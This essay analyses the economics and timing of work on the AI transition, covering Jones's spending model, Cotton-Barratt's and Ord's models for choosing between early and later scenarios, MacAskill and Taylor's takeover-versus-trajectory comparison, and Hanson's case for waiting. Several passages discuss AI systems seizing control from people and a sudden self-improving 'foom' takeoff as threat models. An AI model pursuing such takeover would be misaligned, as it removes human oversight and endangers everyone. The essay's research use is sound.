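The person should keep spending until another dollar on safety brings no more benefit than a dollar of consumption. Jones calculates that this means spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

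| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
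| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the parameters drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

These results look too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, given the paper's figure of $85,000 a year for GDP per person. This spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is worth $10 million. The baseline programme therefore costs about four times what it returns.

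The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. The model measures safety spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life as a multiple of one year's income, which makes lives ten times too valuable relative to the spending. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the best amount to spend becomes 15.8% of GDP at a risk of 10%, 8.3% at a risk of 5%, and zero at the baseline risk of 1%. The best amount is zero for any risk below about 2.4%.

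Large spending can still be justified after this correction, but only for people who think the risk is well above 1%, as many AI researchers do. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who accepts those estimates and the model's other assumptions should still favour many times current spending.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate how much a planner acting for society would give up to eliminate the risk entirely. Even if the risk were around 1%, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, for ever. The estimate assumes that transformative AI would raise growth to 30% a year, so the future being protected is very rich. It is also the value of removing the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do.

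Jones's estimate of how much spending reduces risk is a guess. Applied to the American economy, the baseline implies that the first $100 million would lower the risk of extinction by about one in 90 million. Counting everyone in the world, that would save about 90 expected lives at $1.1 million each, roughly nine times the cost per life in the worked example. Jones assumes that returns barely diminish at such small sums, so the first $100 million does hardly more good than the hundredth. The first projects in a field with few researchers could be much more productive than Jones assumes, provided funders can tell which ones to support.

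### Objections and replies

The objection to acting on very small probabilities has little force against a 10% chance of a scenario involving people alive today. Philosophers illustrate the objection with Pascal's mugging, in which a person who always maximises expected value can hand a wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomically large reward, because a large enough promise outweighs any doubt about whether the stranger will keep it. Many people conclude that very small probabilities should not dominate a decision, which is a good reason to distrust arguments that multiply a one-in-a-trillion chance by trillions of future lives. Governments act on risks much smaller than 10%. Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

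The objection is stronger against a single programme. In the worked example, the chance that the $100 million makes the difference is 10% of one in a million, or one in ten million. Supporters can reply that one vote or one aircraft inspection is also very unlikely to matter. People still vote and inspect aircraft because votes together decide elections and inspections together prevent crashes. The reply works for AI research if the whole effort has a reasonable chance of changing the outcome. If thousands of such programmes together would change almost nothing, the sceptic is right, however likely the transition is.

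David Thorstad, a philosopher, criticises a step that supporters often take when they count future people. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century, and that each century it survives is worth v. Surviving the present century is then worth

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% per century, the future's expected value is 100 centuries' worth. If the risk is 20%, it is only five centuries' worth, so lowering this century's risk by one percentage point does a twentieth as much good. People who think the world is very dangerous and will stay that way therefore have less reason to work on reducing one risk slightly, since some other disaster will probably follow.

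This matters to donors who hope that counting future generations will offset the programme's 25-fold disadvantage against the charity. If a century is worth about as much as the lives of everyone now alive, counting the future multiplies the benefit by 100 in the safer world, which is enough to offset this, but by only five in the more dangerous one. The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. Aschenbrenner and Trammell, whose work Jones discusses, suggest that people may be living through a "time of perils", when they are advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend adequately on safety. If so, surviving this century would be worth a great deal. But a prediction about the next several centuries is harder to support than a 10% chance of the transition in the next 20 years.

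Thorstad's argument hardly affects a calculation that counts only people now alive. Even a 20% risk of extinction per century takes only about 4% off the expected remaining life of someone who would otherwise live another 40 years. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify heavy spending to reduce the risk of catastrophe without giving future generations any weight.

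The complaint that the improvement figures are invented is harder to answer, because no experiment can distinguish a cut in risk of one in a million from a cut of one in a billion. One response is to work backwards from the whole field. Suppose all work on the problem costs $10 billion. A $100 million programme is a hundredth of that, and an average programme of that size would match the charity if the whole field lowered the risk by a quarter of a percentage point in the 10% scenario. That quarter of a point is still a guess, but researchers can at least debate whether it is realistic by examining particular proposals, such as audits for secret loyalties or laws on who may own computing power. However, when returns diminish, the next programme does less good than the average one. A funder who picks the most promising of many guesses will also tend to pick one that is too optimistic.

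Vinding's doubt about basing the work on sudden scenarios concerns opportunity cost, and it applies to money already set aside for AI as well as to money donors might give to malaria instead. Suppose a sudden transition has a 10% chance and a gradual one 90%, with equal stakes. Work on the gradual case is then the better choice if it would improve that case by more than a ninth as much as work on the sudden case would improve the sudden one. It might fall short of that if a gradual transition attracts as many other researchers as Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect, which is one reason some supporters give early scenarios extra weight. Showing that the transition is likely would not settle the matter for either side, because the comparison also depends on what each project would add.

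A higher probability of a transition can also come with a smaller benefit from research, because research takes time to influence decisions. Suppose the chance of a transition within 20 years is 50%, but 40 of those percentage points fall in the next five years, too early for a slow project to have any effect. The chance of a transition that the project could influence is still 10%. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, many projects that made sense in 2016 are now in that position.

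## How much extra weight early scenarios deserve

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that if a transition has a 20% chance of coming early, the early scenario deserves more than 20% of the effort, because people will have done less work on the problem by the time they need the answer.

How much extra weight early scenarios deserve depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. Cotton-Barratt assumed the returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. He had derived this from our ignorance of how hard the problem is.

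### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody can estimate well how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or describe human values precisely. By contrast, the cost of giving every child a laptop is huge but fairly predictable. In an earlier essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggested a simple model in which people solve a problem once they have put in D units of work, and any less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, no tenfold range (100 to 1,000 researcher-years, say) should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

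Suppose D lies somewhere between x and y, and every tenfold range in between is equally likely to contain it. The chance that z units of work will be enough is then

P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

If x is 10 researcher-years and y is 100,000, there are four tenfold ranges with a 25% chance each. A total of 100 researcher-years gives a 25% chance of success, 1,000 gives 50% and 10,000 gives 75%. Every doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points, whether it takes the total from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. The value of one more unit is the slope of this curve,

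dP/dz = 1 / (z × ln(y/x)),

which comes to about 0.11 percentage points at 100 researcher-years and a tenth of that at 1,000.

The relevant z is the total at the deadline, not the total so far. Suppose a researcher adds one year of work now, and other people will have put in 1,000 years by the time anyone needs the answer. The extra year makes a difference only if D falls between 1,000 and 1,001, because the others would solve an easier problem anyway and a harder one would remain unsolved. If the deadline comes early, when the others have put in only 100 years, the extra year makes a difference if D falls between 100 and 101, which is ten times as likely.

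There is some evidence that whole fields have logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher, who found that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States have also stayed roughly steady despite exponentially rising spending. But Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted the leading contributors to various fields, found a logarithmic pattern only in mature ones. In young fields, the number of leading contributors grew more like the square root of the total number of contributors. If returns follow a square root, ten times as much work makes an extra unit about a third as valuable, compared with a tenth under logarithmic returns. Research on the transition is a young field, so its returns may be closer to a square root, though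 a count of leading contributors is a shaky measure of progress.

The logarithmic rule also fails when people know something about how difficult a problem is. For example, a treaty on computing power might take at least several years to draft and ratify, whatever researchers discover. If the early deadline comes sooner than that, extra work on the treaty is worth nothing in the early scenario, however few people are doing it.

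Another problem with measuring progress in researcher-years is that researchers may be using an approach that cannot work. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), an economic model of how people search for solutions, allows for this possibility, so a lack of success in the model could mean either that the problem is hard or that the approach is wrong. If a thousand latecomers all take the same wrong approach, they may add very little, and an early researcher who tried a different one would matter more than the formula implies.

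### Two models with opposite results

For the 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt divided the future into AI that comes soon, within 20 years, and AI that comes later, 20 to 70 years away. His subject was AI safety, but the mathematics is general. His first model compares the direct value of a little extra work on each:

value of soon work / value of later work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the chance of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be (the allowance for nearsightedness), and r is the total relevant work done by the deadline. The r terms are inverted because an extra unit of work is worth one divided by the total. Strictly, the formula should also include the widths of the two difficulty ranges, but Cotton-Barratt left them out of the simple version because they make little difference. Even if one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude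 and the other's only three, the ratio changes by a factor of two.

With his median estimates, the result is

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

AI was four to five times more likely to come later than soon, but an extra unit of work on the soon scenario was still worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario.

This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do afterwards. Cotton-Barratt thought that was wrong, so he built a second model at the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work. Someone who raises the total ever done on a problem by 1% keeps it 1% higher for good, because the whole field grows exponentially from what is already there. Under logarithmic returns a 1% increase is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so the date drops out. What counts is how easy it is to add 1%, and that depends on how much work people have done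 so far, h:

value of soon work / value of later work = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

On this model, work on the later scenario is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the soon scenario. People had done less work on the soon scenario, which made that work easier to expand, but not enough to offset the scenario's lower probability.

No field grows exponentially for seventy years, though fields do attract people partly because others are already in them. Cotton-Barratt said that assuming such growth tilted the second model towards later work, and that he had deliberately made the two models err in different directions. He expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work were probably of similar value, in the sense that neither was hundreds of times better, and that the models weakly supported doing more on the soon scenario. A very good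 opportunity in either would often be better than a typical one in the other.

### How much depends on the estimates

The numbers came from Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. They gave eight estimates of the probability ratio after a discussion, and five estimates of each of the other quantities without one.

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing the problem, soon to later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
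| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1 | 3 | 10 |

With the lowest figure in every row, the direct-value model gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4 ≈ 0.12, which favours later work by a factor of about eight. With the highest figures, it gives 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153. The growth model's results range from 0.17 to 17. Probably no one person held all the extreme views, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

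The estimate most worth debating is the total amount of work each problem will receive. If the chance and the relevance stay at their medians, work on early scenarios is more valuable in the direct-value model whenever the later problem will receive more than three times as much work. Four of the five people who answered that question expected at least five times as much. This is a tiny sample from a single institute, but the condition is not demanding, since the later period is longer and the world will probably be richer.

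The shape of the returns matters just as much. If returns follow a square root rather than a logarithm, the factor of 10 becomes 3.2 and the median result falls from 3.3 to 1.04, almost exactly even. Cotton-Barratt warned in the appendix that the logarithmic assumption was "doing quite a bit of work".

Uncertainty about how many people will join complicates the factor of 10. The expected value of an extra year of research depends on the average of one divided by the total, which can be very different from one divided by the average total. Suppose the later problem is equally likely to receive 100 or 10,000 researcher-years. The average is 5,050, but an extra year is worth as much as it would be if the total were certain to be about 198. Anyone who thinks that few people may join should therefore discount later work much less than the average total suggests.

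The probabilities have changed since 2015, and "soon" now means within five years rather than twenty. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. Dividing that by the remaining 80% gives a ratio of 0.25, close to the old median of 0.22. People who share the much shorter forecasts of Lifland and colleagues would use a ratio closer to 1. The factor of 10 also needs a new estimate, because tenfold growth may be harder for a field that already employs hundreds of people.

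### Dividing the effort

The models value one extra unit of work, but a funder with a whole team has to decide how to divide it. Suppose the size of the team is fixed, the early deadline has probability p, and everyone can move to the later problem once the early date has passed. Let k be the time until the later deadline divided by the time until the early one. If the team gives a share s of its present effort to the early scenario, the early problem receives work in proportion to s and the later one in proportion to k − s. With logarithmic returns, the team should choose s to maximise

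p × ln(s) + (1 − p) × ln(k − s),

and the answer is s = k × p, up to a limit of 100%.

The early scenario's share of present effort should be its probability multiplied by k, the ratio of the time until the later deadline to the time until the early one. If the early deadline has a 20% chance and the later one is twice as far away, the early scenario should get 40% of present effort. If the later deadline is five times as far away, the early scenario should get all of it, because the team will still have four-fifths of its time left if the early date passes without incident. A team that expects to grow has even more reason to start with the early scenario.

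This result depends on being able to switch from early to later scenarios. In *What timelines to act on*, the researcher Delaney lists considerations on each side and counts the ease of switching as a reason to act on shorter timelines, but adds that some work can't be rushed at the end. International agreements may need many steps taken in sequence, and movements grow by recruiting people who then recruit others. A team that spends five years on the early scenario can make up the lost researcher-years by hiring, but it can't hire people who have already built five years of trust in a foreign ministry.

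### Whether early work transfers

Supporters of work on early scenarios also argue that most of it would be useful later. A method for auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, for example, would still be useful if the transition came in 2040 instead of 2028. But work aimed at a 2040 transition may be useless if it comes in 2028, because the work won't be finished.

Suppose a unit of soon work also does a fraction t of the good that a unit of later work would do in the later scenario. In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, soon work is then worth 0.66 + t for every 1 from later work, so it comes out ahead if t is more than about a third, which is a modest requirement. If later work transfers equally well to the early scenario, however, the ranking never changes, because later work gains value too. Supporters therefore need to show that soon work transfers better than later work. A project finished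 early is usually still available later, so they have a good case for research that depends little on circumstances.

Their case is weaker for work that depends on who is in charge and which companies are ahead. In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord gives the example of US export controls on advanced chips. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years of incentive to build its own chip industry. According to Ord, the White House knew about this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. The policy might help in an early scenario and do harm in a later one, which would make t negative.

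Ord expects much else to have changed by 2035. Today's leading companies may have failed in a crash, unemployment may have reached double digits, and voters may accept regulation that seems impossible now. Nine years before his essay, the type of neural network behind today's language models did not exist. Such changes probably affect research on society more than technical research. A study of how income tax should treat AI companies may still apply after them, while a plan that relies on the goodwill of three particular chief executives won't.

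### Comparing 2027, 2035 and 2045

Cotton-Barratt assumed that averting a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever it would occur. MacAskill and Taylor drop that assumption in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026), which compares three worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each date is and compare only leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if that date is correct.

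In the 2027 scenario, one of the current American front-runners develops machine intelligence first, mostly through better software, and governments have made few preparations. By 2035, present-level AI has had almost a decade to spread through the economy, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and takeoff is probably slower.

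MacAskill and Taylor separate two ways of doing good. Takeover impact comes from making AI systems less likely to seize control from people, and equals the reduction in that risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Trajectory impact comes from improving the future that follows if people keep control, for example by preventing a coup, and equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. If the future without takeover is worth 0.27, where the best achievable future is worth 1, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.0027. If that future is worth only 0.21, the same cut is worth 0.0021.

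Each of them multiplied four probabilities to estimate the value of the future without takeover. Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources.

| Estimate for 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
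| Putting people with good enough values in power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future without takeover | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, so the published 0.14 looks like a slip. The order of the dates stays the same.)

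MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about the values of whoever ends up in power, but both rate 2035 highest. In 2027, a small group is more likely to seize control during a fast takeoff. By 2045, authoritarian governments, especially China's, are likely to have more influence. This second judgement has a large effect on Taylor's 2045 figure. Taylor put the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10% for 2027, 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2045, and thought that Chinese dominance would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. If Taylor had treated Chinese dominance as no riskier than American dominance, the 2045 figure would rise to about 0.20, nearly the same as the figure for 2027.

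The future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 world as in the 2027 world by Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore focus on the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could do this, because few others would have time to join them.

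Funders' best strategy differs between early and late scenarios. If the transition came in 2027, experienced people would be scarcer than money, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or so. On a slower timetable, funders would have time to start organisations, train researchers and perhaps pay for large amounts of AI labour. Their resources could also grow. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community, from which much of this funding comes, at 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. They suggest that funders who want to prevent takeover should focus on scenarios around 2035.

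Most research on society aims at trajectory impact, and for this MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend focusing on the longest timelines, 2045 or so, whereas Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model would suggest the opposite. MacAskill and Taylor reason that people are more likely to avoid takeover if they have longer to prepare, which leaves more worlds where improving the trajectory matters. But this effect can't be large unless takeover is very likely in the early scenario. If the chance of avoiding it rose from 80% to 95%, trajectory work would become less than a fifth more valuable. A tenfold difference in how many people are working on the problem would matter far more. The recommendation depends on whether one project can improve the future more in 2045 than in 2027, and MacAskill and Taylor say they are unsure. Researchers will understand the issues better by 2045, but they may have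 lost the access they now have to the leading companies.

Neither of them puts much weight on the figures. They call the piece a rough research note and some of the inputs "illegible guesses", and they say the short timeline could easily have come first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They first expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, but became less sure when they considered China. They want readers to keep the method of asking what else has to go right for a piece of work to matter.

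Delaney points out that the choice also depends on the overall level of risk, so two people who agree about dates can disagree about which scenarios to prepare for. Suppose the early scenario has a 20% chance of happening and would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, while the later one has an 80% chance and would carry a 3% risk. The early scenario then accounts for 6 of the 8.4 percentage points of total risk, so people who want to prevent catastrophe should mostly work on it. But someone who thinks an early transition would almost certainly end badly whatever anyone does should work on later ones, where effort might still change the result. Delaney slightly favours early scenarios and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks the transition is 30% likely to have happened.

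### Projects that pay off slowly

Ord agrees that people should hedge towards early arrival, giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He thinks governments and universities hedge far too little. But he suspects that the people who already work on the transition may be hedging too much, and have begun to bet on early arrival instead of insuring against it.

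Ord worries that people will neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. The risk of finishing too late reduces such a project's value less than people tend to think. A book with a one-in-five chance of coming out too late keeps 80% of its expected value. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), his interview with Wiblin, he allows that a five-year project may lose as much as half its value to this risk, but says this hardly matters if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

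Subtracting the chance of being late is not enough if early scenarios also deserve extra weight, as Ord acknowledges. Suppose a quick project does one unit of good whenever the transition comes, and that this unit counts L times over if it comes early. A slow project does m units of good, but only if the transition comes late. If p is the chance that it comes early, the slow project is better when

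m > 1 + L × p/(1 − p).

If p is 20% and early scenarios get no extra weight, the slow project needs to be only 1.25 times as good. An extra weight of 10, Cotton-Barratt's median for the difference in total work, raises that to 3.5 times. With the same weight and p at 50%, it rises to 11 times. Ord's advice therefore holds up well on his own forecast, but on the shortest forecasts it holds only for exceptional projects.

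Some projects are exceptional. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord also remembers not knowing what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found that field. But Ord picked these examples after they had succeeded. Most new organisations never grow like that, so a person deciding whether to start one should set m to the average result, including the failures.

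Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post by Trevor Levin, considers a more ordinary case, someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy and be 40% more effective every year from then until 2036. Levin bases the comparison on when the important decisions about AI will happen, because many will come years before or after any particular technical milestone. He uses a rough division by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. On these figures the degree comes out slightly ahead, with 1.4 × 45 = 63 points against 15 + 45 = 60 for starting work immediately.

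Levin then triples the weight of the years before 2029, when fewer people will be working on the problem and it is easier to see what to do, and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. After rescaling, the weights become about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The degree now scores 61 points, compared with 87 for the alternative. Levin warns that the multipliers may be badly wrong, since he adapted them from a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question. The exact multiplier hardly matters for this decision, because any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029 would make the degree the worse choice. A degree that made its holder three times as effective would still be worth taking.

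Fear of looking foolish can distort these choices in either direction. Cotton-Barratt thought it kept people away from early scenarios, because someone who spends twenty years preparing for an unlikely event will probably not see it happen and will feel they wasted their time. Ord thinks the same fear puts people off slow projects, because they imagine AI making years of work obsolete just before they finish. In both cases people would feel real regret, but that would not show that they made the wrong decision at the time.

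An organisation can prepare for several dates at once. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats a wide range of timelines as plausible, including very capable AI before 2030. It concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach, with measures they could put in place if time is short. Ord compares governments to a town below a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, but it should also begin earthworks to divert the lava, even though they will be useless if the volcano erupts before they are finished.

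Ord would have individuals specialise in particular periods, as long as somebody is working on each plausible one. Delaney thinks people already in AI companies or important government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines and school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about when the transition is likely to come.

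## Which research keeps its value when done early

Research done years before the transition can be useless by the time it happens, because the world it describes has changed. Some kinds of work go out of date much faster than others. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) sets out five factors that change the value of work depending on when people do it. Nearsightedness favours waiting, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth favour starting early. Ord was writing about all risks that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, but the factors apply to research on the transition with little change.

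### Ord's five factors

Nearsightedness can waste early work in several ways. People may study the wrong risk, or the wrong part of the right one. Others might have done the work anyway, or might later build tools that make it easy. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Cotton-Barratt's models from the following year allow for this. *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson, shows how early work can lose value. It describes in detail how a society of emulated human brains might live and work. AI has since advanced through language models instead, so much of that detail may never apply, although the economics of a workforce that grows by copying still does.

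Course setting means finding out whether a field is working on the right things. Suppose a review convinces 100 researchers that they would do more good by studying how a small group might seize power. If the review comes out five years sooner, it redirects another 500 researcher-years.

Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean any lasting increase in a person's or organisation's abilities, provided the increase needs little upkeep. A labour economist who spends six months learning how companies train AI systems can use that knowledge in every later paper, so it helps to learn it early. Organisations benefit in the same way from better management, or from anything that makes them less likely to collapse. The benefit shrinks if little time is left, as Levin's example of the master's degree showed.

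Growth means using work now to obtain more work later, as when a professor starts a graduate seminar on the economics of AI. Ord thought that an early hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of later work, whereas money in the stock market might buy only twice as much labour after two or three decades. He warned that a movement may change its values or fall apart if it grows too fast, and that growth slows once the most interested people have joined.

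Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen in order. For example, before a large legislature would adopt a new way of sharing the income from machines, tax economists might need to define that income, and then a small country might need to try the scheme for several years. Having ten times as many economists could not shorten the trial tenfold. Ord was least sure about this factor, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Legislation usually takes longer, so serial depth probably matters more for research on society than he assumed.

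Ord concluded that people should spend more of the following decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks to later decades. Money, political influence and committed supporters lose the least value when people can't foresee which problems will matter, because they can be applied to whichever ones do. He allowed for some early research on specific risks, but valued it for its side effects. It could show whether a risk was credible, earn academic respect and give a movement something concrete to discuss.

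That advice was for people who expected to have a long time. In a survey Ord cited, the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, which was then 26 years away. Ord's median in 2026 was 2038, nearly the same date but only 12 years away. The decade he wanted to devote to preparation ended in 2024, so by his schedule more people should now be doing specific research.

### Steering a technology before anyone understands it

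In 1980 the British researcher David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects any attempt to prepare for a new technology. A technology is easiest to steer early in its development, when people know least about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

For example, a legislature could easily ban AI systems from owning companies if none yet owned one, but legislators would have little idea what the ban was preventing. If thousands of firms and several pension funds already depended on the practice, legislators would know exactly what it did, but stopping it would be very expensive.

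The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Early action looks less attractive here than in Collingridge's version, because bad rules can also become hard to remove.

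*Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (Parson, Lempert and colleagues, 2019) treats the dilemma as a persistent tension, but not one that makes control impossible. That seems right, since knowledge and power both change gradually. Legislators may have some years in which they know a fair amount and can still act without too much difficulty or expense.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted societies to make decisions they could easily reverse, by keeping several options open, avoiding large fixed costs and watching for mistakes. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. Researchers who follow his advice would spend less time predicting which uses of AI will do harm and more time finding out which uses would be hard to undo. The advice works less well if the transition is sudden, because small reversible steps take time. Collingridge also recognised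 that competition between firms or countries can narrow the options, which is a serious difficulty for AI.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, divides the ability to intervene into four parts: technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A government can develop much of this before it knows what the intervention will be, just as a town can train a fire brigade without knowing which house will burn. Research that helps governments build this ability should therefore keep its value longer than research on exactly which intervention to make.

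### What a finding is worth if it may expire

The value of information is how much a study improves the expected result of a decision. Suppose a government must choose between a policy suited to a gradual transition, which has a 60% chance, and one suited to a sudden transition, which has a 40% chance. The right policy yields a benefit of 100 and the wrong one yields nothing. Without a study, the government should prepare for the gradual transition, with an expected benefit of 60. A study that identifies the right scenario 80% of the time raises the expected benefit to 80, so it is worth 20.

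Now suppose researchers do the study long before the decision, and there is only a 30% chance that the finding will still apply. If it doesn't, the government goes back to its original choice. The expected payoff is

0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66,

so the study is worth 6 instead of 20.

Even this assumes that officials can tell when a finding has expired. If they can't, and an expired finding is no better than a coin toss, the study identifies the right policy only

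0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%

of the time. The government would do slightly better by ignoring the study and preparing for the gradual transition, so the study is worth nothing. Researchers can avoid some of this loss by listing the assumptions that would have to remain true, so that an official ten years later can check them.

A study done just before the decision would be worth the full 20 if there were time to do it. A government that could afford only one study, at the same price early or late, should therefore wait if the chance of having time later was more than 30%. An early study is easier to justify if its findings are likely to last or if later researchers can build on it.

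The value of a study also falls if some policy works reasonably well in every scenario. Suppose a third policy yields 70 whether the transition is gradual or sudden. The study is worth only 10, because the government could get 70 without it. If the third policy yields 90, the study is worthless, because even if the study found that the transition will be gradual, the policy designed for that case would have an expected payoff of only about 86.

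Miles Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI, made a similar point about forecasting in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022). He thought that most of the work needed was the same across a reasonable range of dates for AGI: improving risk assessment, getting competent people into governments and companies, helping AI developers coordinate, and starting serious regulation. In about ten years of work on AI policy, he had seen few cases where more confidence about the date would have helped much. He and his colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at generating text and images between 2020 and 2022, but this did not help them prepare much. People still had to examine each system once it existed and persuade others who had paid no attention to the forecasts.

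Brundage thought timeline research had already served its most useful purpose, showing that AGI was a serious subject. Researchers had produced credible surveys, and leading scientists had said publicly that AGI was plausible within decades. He doubted that slightly better evidence would persuade the remaining sceptics, and he did not think policymakers needed everyone to agree.

Brundage made an exception for extreme differences, such as one year versus a hundred. The gap between Lifland and colleagues' date of 2027 and the 2050 date from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is much smaller, but it can still change a decision. Levin's master's degree and the export controls that Ord discusses could each be a good or bad idea depending on which date is right. Brundage said that realistic examples of dates changing policy conclusions would make him reconsider, and the export controls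 may be one. His doubts still apply to another survey or round of debate, but new measurements may be more useful, since METR's work at Anthropic moved some forecasts by a year or more in 2026.

### The case for waiting

Hanson has argued for more than a decade that most people should leave AI risk until later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he agrees that AI will eventually deserve a great deal of effort, but argues that people will know more later and that money saved now will have grown by then. He also thinks that useful work on preventing failures usually starts from a detailed design. For example, engineers need the plans for a nuclear plant, not just the abstract idea of one, before they can ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts.

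Hanson asks his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or police invasions of privacy. He thinks people should build a field only shortly before they need it.

Hanson accepts that a sudden, local takeoff, which he and others call "foom", would justify working early. In that scenario, a small team finds a way for its AI to improve itself, and within hours to months the AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Nobody could intervene after it started. In a 2017 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he gives one other possible reason to act now, the wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one. He doubts that this is possible or worthwhile.

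Without foom, he expects society to restrain AI through law, competition, social norms and politics, as it already restrains firms and armies. These organisations are far more capable than any individual, yet most people don't need to worry about how other people's companies are run, because the owners have good reason to stay in control. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it.

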